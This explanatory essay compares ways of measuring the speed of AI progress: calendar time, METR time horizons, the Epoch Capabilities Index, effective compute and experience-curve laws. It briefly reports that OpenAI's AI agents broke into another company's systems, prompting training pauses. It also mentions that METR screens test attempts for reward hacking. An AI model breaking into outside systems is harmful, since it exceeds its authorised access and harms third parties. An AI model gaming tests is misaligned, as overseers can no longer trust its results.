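# Measuring AI progress by calendar time and by development milestones

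## What a statement about the speed of AI progress contains

The speed of AI progress is the rate at which AI systems gain capability. Forecasts and laws mostly state it in calendar time, as the gain per month or year. AI companies increasingly use development-based measures, which relate the gain to the work that produced it, such as a new model, a tenfold increase in computing power, or a stretch of research. Someone who knows only one of these figures can badly misjudge what a company is doing.

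In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met, on schedule and by its own measurements, a goal it had set the previous autumn. The goal was to develop an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The same document reported that OpenAI had paused some of the training of its newest models, and then restricted it more tightly, after its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July. Fortune (2026) covered both developments in one article. Together they leave open whether OpenAI's progress that summer was fast or slow.

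The goal was met on schedule, but in August OpenAI had written that it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and in September it added that overall progress would probably lag behind its figures for how much researchers use AI agents. Whether progress was slow cannot be answered without specifying what is progressing and what its speed is measured against.

A statement about the speed of AI progress gives a ratio of progress to some other quantity, such as time. Neither part of the ratio is settled. Progress might mean a gain in a test score or reaching a company's own milestone, and it can be measured per year, per model or per unit of computing power. Many disagreements about whether AI is speeding up arise because two people use different ratios without saying so, and sometimes because one person switches ratios partway through an argument.

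### From an experiment to a release

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date, and the public frontier is the part that companies have released. Getting a model to the frontier takes several steps, and most development-based denominators come from one of these steps.

The work begins with experiments. According to OpenAI, researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge the ideas that work into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest.

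The next stage is the large training run, called pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how an algorithm adjusts a model's internal connections to reduce its errors on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then refine this model in post-training, either by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. RL was the kind of training that OpenAI paused. Developers alternate post-training with testing until the model meets their specifications. They then add an interface, filters and tools, use the finished system inside the company, and release it to customers or hold it back.

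In practice the stages overlap, and their relative importance changes. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power used while a model is answering, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger pre-training runs. A measure that counts only pre-training therefore misses a growing share of development. Release dates can also mislead, because a delayed release makes a model appear later on a chart, whatever it could already do inside the company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts how the company delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its main new model that summer, while it strengthened protections against misuse.

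### What goes on top of the fraction

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the much later o1 and o3 would probably both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, an older and far easier test. The scores would not show which model is better in either case. Models often reach the top of a new benchmark's range within months, which makes these benchmarks poorly suited to measuring long-term trends.

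Their remedy is to put every model and every benchmark on one scale. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark climb with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues then searched for the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks share many models, the fit can rank even two models that never took the same test. Neither dates nor computing power enter into it, so the steady rise over time that they found does not come from an assumption that capability rises with time.

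The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model estimated from many benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. It cautions that only differences between models' scores, or changes in the slope of a trend, are meaningful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November 2026 was 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number per model is a simplification.

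A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of time-horizon estimates.

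When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If models improve steadily on the index, their time horizon doubles repeatedly, so the same models form a straight line on a plot of the index and an increasingly steep curve on a plot of the horizon.

### What goes underneath

Calendar time is the number of days, months or years that pass, regardless of how much work people do in them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a natural measure of development, but it undercounts because it leaves out improvements in methods.

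Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches a given level of capability with a quarter of the operations that the old method needed, a training run with the new method counts for four times its physical compute. The figure is always relative to some older set of methods, and it is an estimate that researchers mostly infer from records of past models.

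Research automation, the use of AI systems to research and engineer new ones, can be part of either half of such a statement. A company may treat an automation milestone as progress in itself, and more automation may also increase how much development happens each year.

### When one half changes

Some changes to the fraction are harmless because they only convert units, like changing miles to kilometres. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale. For readers unfamiliar with these units, they suggest thinking in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". Those two models are 1.05 units apart, so the frontier was moving about half a jump a year.

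How well a model does can depend on what is measured. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI, by 166 to 164, but behind it on an index of software engineering benchmarks alone, by 164 to 167. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its own index.

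A dispute from November 2026 concerns the same gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's time horizon greatly overstate what AI can do. He finds that AI manages much shorter jobs on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that these capabilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The claims are compatible. A benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, and Naam thinks this favours tidy work over messy work. His objection is a strong one against using a benchmark horizon to forecast what AI will do in an office or a laboratory, but it is not evidence that progress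 on the benchmark tasks has slowed.

Even a single phrase, such as "algorithmic progress", can refer to two different quantities. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares an older estimate, that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, with a new estimate of 16- to 60-fold. The older estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and focuses on pre-training. The new one covers 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and tracks the model that reached each capability level with the least compute.

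People also keep proposing new numerators. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a metric of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A series for base models leaves out everything post-training adds.

It is just as easy to change the denominator without noticing. Suppose a company used to release one model a year, each 10 points better than the last, and now releases two a year, each 5 points better. The gain per model has halved, but the gain per year is the same. Two observers can argue about whether the company has slowed down if neither specifies whether they mean progress per model or per year.

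### The two factors in a yearly figure

Calendar speed and development-based speed fit together in one identity:

capability gained per year = capability gained per unit of development × units of development per year

It holds by arithmetic for any unit of development. It is useful because it separates how much progress each piece of work yields from how much work gets done in a year.

A hypothetical model gains 15 index points with every tenfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, progress runs at 15 points a year. If it grows only 3.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about two years (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10), so calendar speed halves to about 7.5 points a year, while the gain per tenfold increase is still 15 points. The table adds two cases in which the gain per tenfold increase has fallen instead.

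| Case | Points per tenfold step | Growth of effective compute in a year | Tenfold steps a year | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 | 10-fold | 1 | 15 |
| Slower growth | 15 | 3.2-fold | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Lower yield | 7.5 | 10-fold | 1 | 7.5 |
| Lower yield, faster growth | 7.5 | 100-fold | 2 | 15 |

A developer that is short of chips and a developer whose methods have become less effective can both progress at 7.5 points a year. Another tenfold step would gain the first developer 15 points and the second 7.5. In the last row, progress stays at 15 points a year because the developer takes twice as many steps, so the yearly rate doesn't show that each step now yields half as much.

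For real models, the yearly figure is much easier to observe than either factor. *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess, as its writer's personal view and not Epoch AI's, that better software alone multiplies effective compute about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That range equals 0.3 to 1.7 tenfold steps a year. If a frontier gains 15 points in a year, an analyst who credits it with one tenfold step will infer a yield of 15 points per step, while an analyst who credits it with two will infer 7.5. The efficiency gain may also differ between small and large training runs, in which case any single multiplier is only an approximation.

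The factors can also influence each other. If AI systems take over part of the research, a gain in capability this year can increase the amount of development next year. OpenAI calls this effect recursive self-improvement.

These terms help explain OpenAI's news from the summer. The company's autumn follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), divides AI research into inputs (compute, data, human labour, AI agents), the process that converts them, and outputs (more capable models). The research intern is an advance in the process and may raise how much development OpenAI completes in a year. The training restrictions cut an input and so lowered that amount, at least for the models they covered. Neither piece of news was about outputs, so nobody could work out from them how much capability OpenAI was gaining per year.

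Outputs came later, after OpenAI had paused again in September and resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it five points above GPT-6 Astra on the company's own combined index, which uses a different scale from the ECI. Those five points are a gain per release, and dividing them by the time between the two releases gives a calendar speed. Even that speed would not show how much the pauses slowed progress, because no one knows what model OpenAI would have had without them.

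## Plotting capability against release dates

Comparing two releases from one company shows how fast it progressed over a few months. To measure how fast the whole frontier is moving, analysts plot many models' capability against their release dates and find the slope of a line through the best ones. METR does this with time horizons, and Epoch AI does it with the ECI.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

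METR begins by timing people on the tasks it uses to test AI systems. Time Horizon 1.1, the test suite it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires are professionals with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

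The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who finished it, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody tried the task or nobody finished it, a researcher usually estimates its length. The professionals come to each task with little background, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would usually need less time.

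METR then gives each model tools and has it attempt every task, usually six to eight times. The model can take many steps in each attempt, which ends in a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for reward hacking, in which a model passes without doing the intended work.

To turn the passes and fails into a horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results. METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, gives the formula as

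p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped curve like the one in the ECI formula. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is 50%. A computer searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Tasks that belong to a large family of similar tasks each get less weight, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not count as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

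If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1 (using natural logarithms), the formula gives it a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a great deal in reliability.

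A 50% success rate is also an average over quite different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's older suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From horizons to a doubling time

A quantity that keeps doubling at regular intervals forms a straight line if the vertical axis is logarithmic. METR takes the models that were at the frontier when they came out and fits

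log₂ h = a + b × d

where d is the release date in days and b is the number of doublings per day. The doubling time is 1/b. For just two models the same idea gives

doubling time = days between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

METR's January table lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 (March 2023) and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, in 32 months, at about 150 days per doubling. METR's regression over the same period gives 131 days because it also uses the models in between, which do not lie exactly on the line joining these two.

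For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that steady doubling fit the data much better than a constant gain per year or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. It also decided against a curve that levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. With data from only the early part of such a curve, small differences would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

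*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up from 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new fits with its announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, and the estimated doubling time depended heavily on the start date of the fit. The last column of the table extends each trend by one year from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, using 320 × 2^(365 ÷ doubling time in days).

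| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one more year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

Opus 4.5 is the same in every row. After a second year the gap widens to about 70 hours on the slowest trend and 1,600 on the fastest, or less than two working weeks compared with forty.

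A long window averages over years in which the pace may have changed, while a short one follows the recent pace more closely but uses fewer models, each with a noisy score. METR's confidence interval for the fit from 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and METR gave no interval for the fit from 2024. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the chart shows a trend over several years but is too imprecise to show one over shorter periods. It gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out fifteen months after GPT-4 and was plainly more capable, although the two models' intervals overlap substantially.

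This is a good reason to distrust the 89-day figure as a precise number, but a weaker reason to fall back on 197 days. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put growth at about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, or a doubling every three and a half months. In January, Cotra had started from the slower trend and guessed a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

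### How much the slope depends on the human times

The human times are the weakest measurements in the procedure, and errors in them could change the slope of the trend or only its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis treating those times as uncertain. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

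This is mostly because the horizons are plotted on a logarithmic scale. If METR's professionals all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its true length, and the line would sit one doubling too high with the same slope. An error changes the slope only if its proportional size varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, which he could not test: METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the true slope would be steeper than the published one.

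Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different kind of distortion. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian dropped that assumption and found, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost as METR assumes elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps.

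Frontier models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, at 60 minutes. This may explain some of the steepness in the fits that start in 2023 or 2024. It cannot explain the sixfold growth after the original paper, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes when that period began.

The choice of tasks can also change the slope. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's older suite of 170 tasks, compared with 131 on the newer one. The newer tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the newer tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Together, the checks suggest that errors in timing affect the slope far less than a change in the start date or the task list.

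### Readings near the limit of the tests

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The calculation had penalized steep curves, which made all the fitted curves too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so most of the data on it comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a shallower curve through that data falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

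A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the 89-day rate. The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates the correction. If the full 20% applied to it, the three projections would fall to about 15, 30 and 74 hours, and the ratios between them would stay the same.

The larger problem is that the tests are nearly too easy for the best models. METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes to locate a horizon. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. No task was longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

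Estimates had already become very uncertain below that limit. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval covers more than three and a half doublings, which is eleven months of progress at the fastest of the January rates and almost two years at the slowest. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

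METR's March post traces several reasons for the noise:

- **Failures on easy tasks.** Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the formula can only accommodate such failures with a shallow curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed everything under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.
- **A handful of tasks.** About 15% of the suite is public. Without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon fell to a little over 7 hours, mainly because it had done very well on a few machine-learning optimisation problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.
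- **Rough task lengths.** About a fifth of METR's estimated lengths are off by more than a factor of four. The longest tasks are likely to be overestimates, as extreme values in noisy data usually are. One method of correcting for this lowers frontier horizons by about 30%, but anything from no change to a 60% cut remains possible.

METR still regards the selection of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis.

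In November METR published an update in which Kinniment and colleagues assessed public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did much worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new suite addresses the shortage of long tasks, but the steady trend still describes work that a computer can mark.

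### Many benchmarks on one scale

The ECI is a second measure of progress over the same years. It does not require timing people on tasks, because each benchmark's difficulty is estimated from the models' scores.

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1 in the ECI formula. On the easy test, model A scores 88% and model B scores 50%. Since σ(2) is 88% and σ(0) is 50%, A is 2 units ahead of B. On the hard test, A scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is 2 units ahead of A. B and C never took the same test, but the fit places C 4 units ahead of B. The scale can keep extending upwards as models approach the maximum score on old benchmarks, provided that some models take both the old tests and the new ones.

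In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI plotted the highest ECI score to date against release dates. It found that the record rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. The rise from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025 to the November 2026 record of 174 was 18 or 19 points a year. Two scores are too few to establish that the pace changed again, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

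The ECI and METR's chart agree fairly well. If each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 5 ECI points, a gain of 15 points a year means three doublings a year, or one every 122 days, which is close to METR's figure of 131 days since 2023. The earlier rate of 8 points a year would mean a doubling about every 230 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be, because the figure of 5 points per doubling comes from models that appear on both scales.

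### What a change of slope reveals about its cause

A change of slope is evidence that the yearly rate changed, and of roughly when and by how much. The date can help rule out explanations. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), only at the end of 2024. If reasoning models caused the whole ECI acceleration, the bend must really have come some months after April. That is quite possible, because a line with one bend is a simplification, and fitting one to a gradual acceleration would also produce a bend.

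The slope alone cannot separate causes that act at the same time. Faster growth in effective compute, a larger capability gain from each tenfold increase in that compute, a surge in hiring, or AI systems that speed up their own developers' research could each have raised the pace from 8 to 15 points a year.

Choosing between such explanations requires looking inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on training and compute data, interviews, and the scores of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated a speed-up of about two times on well-defined tasks and considered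 anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible.

METR could not determine from the index why progress had accelerated. It ruled out faster growth in compute by examining Anthropic's data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but, on METR's analysis, could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI, but it stressed that this figure was uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

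The public record can also be explained in other ways. Naam points out that Anthropic started behind the frontier, so much of its acceleration was catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much AI contributed. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, the factor of two depends partly on the choice of baseline, much as the doubling time depends partly on the year in which the fit begins. METR's access gives its estimate more weight than an inference from public scores, but the 80% figure is still a judgement rather than a measurement.

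### What release dates leave out

Measuring speed against dates is much easier than that kind of investigation. Release dates are public and don't need to be estimated. METR can test a model in one or two weeks without knowing what it cost to train or how many people worked on it. METR also publishes its results and analysis code, so a critic can rerun the analysis and check which conclusions hold, as ErnestScribbler did. The Anthropic assessment took 11 weeks of privileged access, and much of its most useful evidence remains secret.

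Plotting capability against release dates is simple, but it leaves out the effort behind each release. A company's line can stay straight while its research budget grows fivefold. If the line steepens after the company doubles its staff, the chart cannot show whether the researchers became any more productive.

Delayed releases distort the chart, and it also has gaps because METR does not manage to test every new model. In mid-2026, METR still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

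Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes it harder to argue that the company's rate of progress has stayed the same. METR's chart included three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that the public models alone could support a constant rate with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but no longer thinks that reading is tenable with the internal models added. Anthropic had earlier estimated the speed-up at 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9 and attributes the difference to the newer, unreleased models.

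## Plotting capability against compute and research effort

Forecasters of earlier technologies faced the same choice of axis. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane falls by a constant factor each time the total number built doubles. This became known as Wright's law, and it uses cumulative production as a proxy for accumulated effort. Moore's law, in its general form, is that cost falls by a constant factor every year, regardless of how much is produced. A chart of AI capability against release date has the form of Moore's law, while one against compute or research effort has the form of Wright's.

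### Why time and effort fit almost equally well

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory, using 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production figures for each. For each technology, they picked a past year, fitted each formula to the data up to then, and forecast later costs that they already knew, then repeated this for other years. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of its ratio to the true cost, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted the same as a forecast of half.

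Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but its lead over Moore's law was only about a tenth of the typical difference between technologies. A formula combining time with cumulative production fit past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Putting both variables into one regression may therefore fail to settle the question for AI.

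The two laws perform alike for an algebraic reason. With t for time, they are

Moore: log cost = a − m × t

Wright: log cost = b − w × log(cumulative production)

If production grows exponentially, cumulative production does too, and its logarithm is a straight line in time, c + g × t. Putting that line into Wright's law gives

log cost = (b − w × c) − (w × g) × t

which is Moore's law with m = w × g. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost all of their cases, and that the w they measured lay close to m ÷ g.

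The same substitution works for AI. Suppose capability C rises with the logarithm of effort E, so that C = a + k × log E, and effort grows exponentially from a starting level E₀, so that log E = log E₀ + g × t. Then

C = (a + k × log E₀) + (k × g) × t

and capability is a straight line in time with slope k × g. Here k is the yield of each unit of development and g is the amount of development in a year. A steady line on METR's or Epoch AI's chart is what one would expect if effort drove progress, and also what one would expect if progress simply came with time.

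The two explanations predict different costs only if g, the growth rate of production, changes. When Nagy and colleagues wrote their paper, production of solar panels was doubling about every three years. If it had begun to double every eighteen months, costs would eventually have fallen twice as fast under Wright's law but at the same pace as before under Moore's law. Their database had too few such changes to decide between the laws.

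Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) showed in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that, if Wright's law is true, its forecasts are more accurate when the growth of production has varied more, because varied growth gives a better estimate of w. If growth has been perfectly constant, Wright's law and Moore's law have the same expected error. Growth had been fairly smooth in most of the 51 products they examined, so Wright's law had little advantage. They recommend Moore's law for forecasting costs at a given date under business as usual, since a forecast from Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. Wright's law is better for predicting the effect of a policy that would change production, provided that production causes the fall in cost.

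It might not, because cheaper goods also sell better, so falling costs can drive production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided this problem by studying the Second World War, when battlefield needs rather than prices determined how much the United States produced. Output soared and then fell. Production of one Ford armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the next spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling as the total built went up. Across hundreds of military products, experience and the passage of time each accounted for about half of the fall in cost. In AI, too, causation can run both ways, since a better model earns money that pays for more compute. But AI developers' effort has mostly grown, so outsiders have no comparable rise and fall from which to estimate how much progress comes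 from effort and how much from the passage of time.

### Estimating effective compute

Effective compute is one way to quantify E. To estimate the efficiency gain from better methods, researchers measure how much less compute newer methods need to reach a fixed level of performance. They then multiply that gain by the growth in physical training compute.

The obstacle is again that everything grew at once. Newer models had both more compute and better methods, so a simple comparison of old and new models cannot show how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues get round this by looking inside families of models that a developer trained with the same methods at different sizes. On their original capability scale, they write

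C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Within a family b stays the same, so the slope of capability against ln F gives k. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, and the average k was 0.168.

With that value they could calculate b for every other model. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, which means that the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

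e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Better methods alone would therefore raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total rise of 0.55. Fivefold annual growth in compute would add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27. These add up to roughly the right total because b is whatever compute leaves unexplained, so the match doesn't confirm the method.

Sixfold is the central estimate, and the full range is from 1 to 50. Most of that uncertainty comes from k. The LLaMA 2 family implies a fourfold gain a year and the original LLaMA family a fivefold one, but LLaMA 3.1 implies about twentyfold. Extra compute helped the LLaMA 3.1 models less, so better methods must account for more of the frontier's progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate for the whole frontier depends on twelve models from a single company.

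Their checks support the capability scale more than they support this estimate. They fitted a formula that converts capability scores into time horizons, using about 60% of the models that METR had also tested, and validated it on the rest. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. They also simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. With a realistic amount of noise, their method detected the change within two to three months if all models sped up, but it raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. They checked the efficiency estimate mainly by comparing it with earlier work, which gave lower but broadly consistent figures.

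The formula also uses a single k for all methods, which assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. This assumption went untested for lack of data, but there is evidence against it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Extrapolating to frontier amounts of compute, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and all other changes contributed a factor of only about 2.6. Someone training small models may therefore have seen few of the gains that a frontier developer did.

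### What each estimate holds fixed

Published rates of efficiency gain differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because researchers hold different things fixed.

The familiar figure of about threefold a year comes from an earlier study that Ho published with other colleagues in 2024. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of text prediction after pre-training. By Tadepalli's account, that compute halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

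The sixfold estimate is for a fixed score on the combined benchmark scale. It covers finished frontier models, so it includes gains from post-training. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the highest b at each date, which may not be the most capable, the rate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

MIRI's catch-up figure of 16- to 60-fold is measured at a capability level that some model has already reached. Developers who later match that level with less compute know that it is attainable, and they may be able to copy methods or train on a stronger model's answers. A high rate of catch-up is good evidence about how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls, but much weaker evidence about how fast methods improve at the frontier, where there is nobody to copy.

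Growth in effective compute combines growth in physical compute with gains in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that physical compute grows fivefold a year for the models with the most training compute. The table multiplies that figure by each efficiency estimate. Its last column shows the ECI points gained per tenfold increase in effective compute, based on the ECI's recent pace of 15 points a year.

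| Held fixed | Efficiency gain in a year | Growth of effective compute in a year | Tenfold steps a year | ECI points per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction after pre-training | 3-fold | 15-fold | 1.2 | 13 |
| Benchmark capability, low end | none | 5-fold | 0.7 | 21 |
| Benchmark capability, central | 6-fold | 30-fold | 1.5 | 10 |
| Benchmark capability, high end | 50-fold | 250-fold | 2.4 | 6 |
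| Catch-up, low end | 16-fold | 80-fold | 1.9 | 8 |
| Catch-up, high end | 60-fold | 300-fold | 2.5 | 6 |

Every row describes the same frontier moving at the same calendar speed, but a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to anywhere from 6 to 21 points, depending on which estimate an analyst picks. The catch-up rows are also doubtful because they combine figures for different models, taking efficiency from cheap followers and compute growth from the largest training runs.

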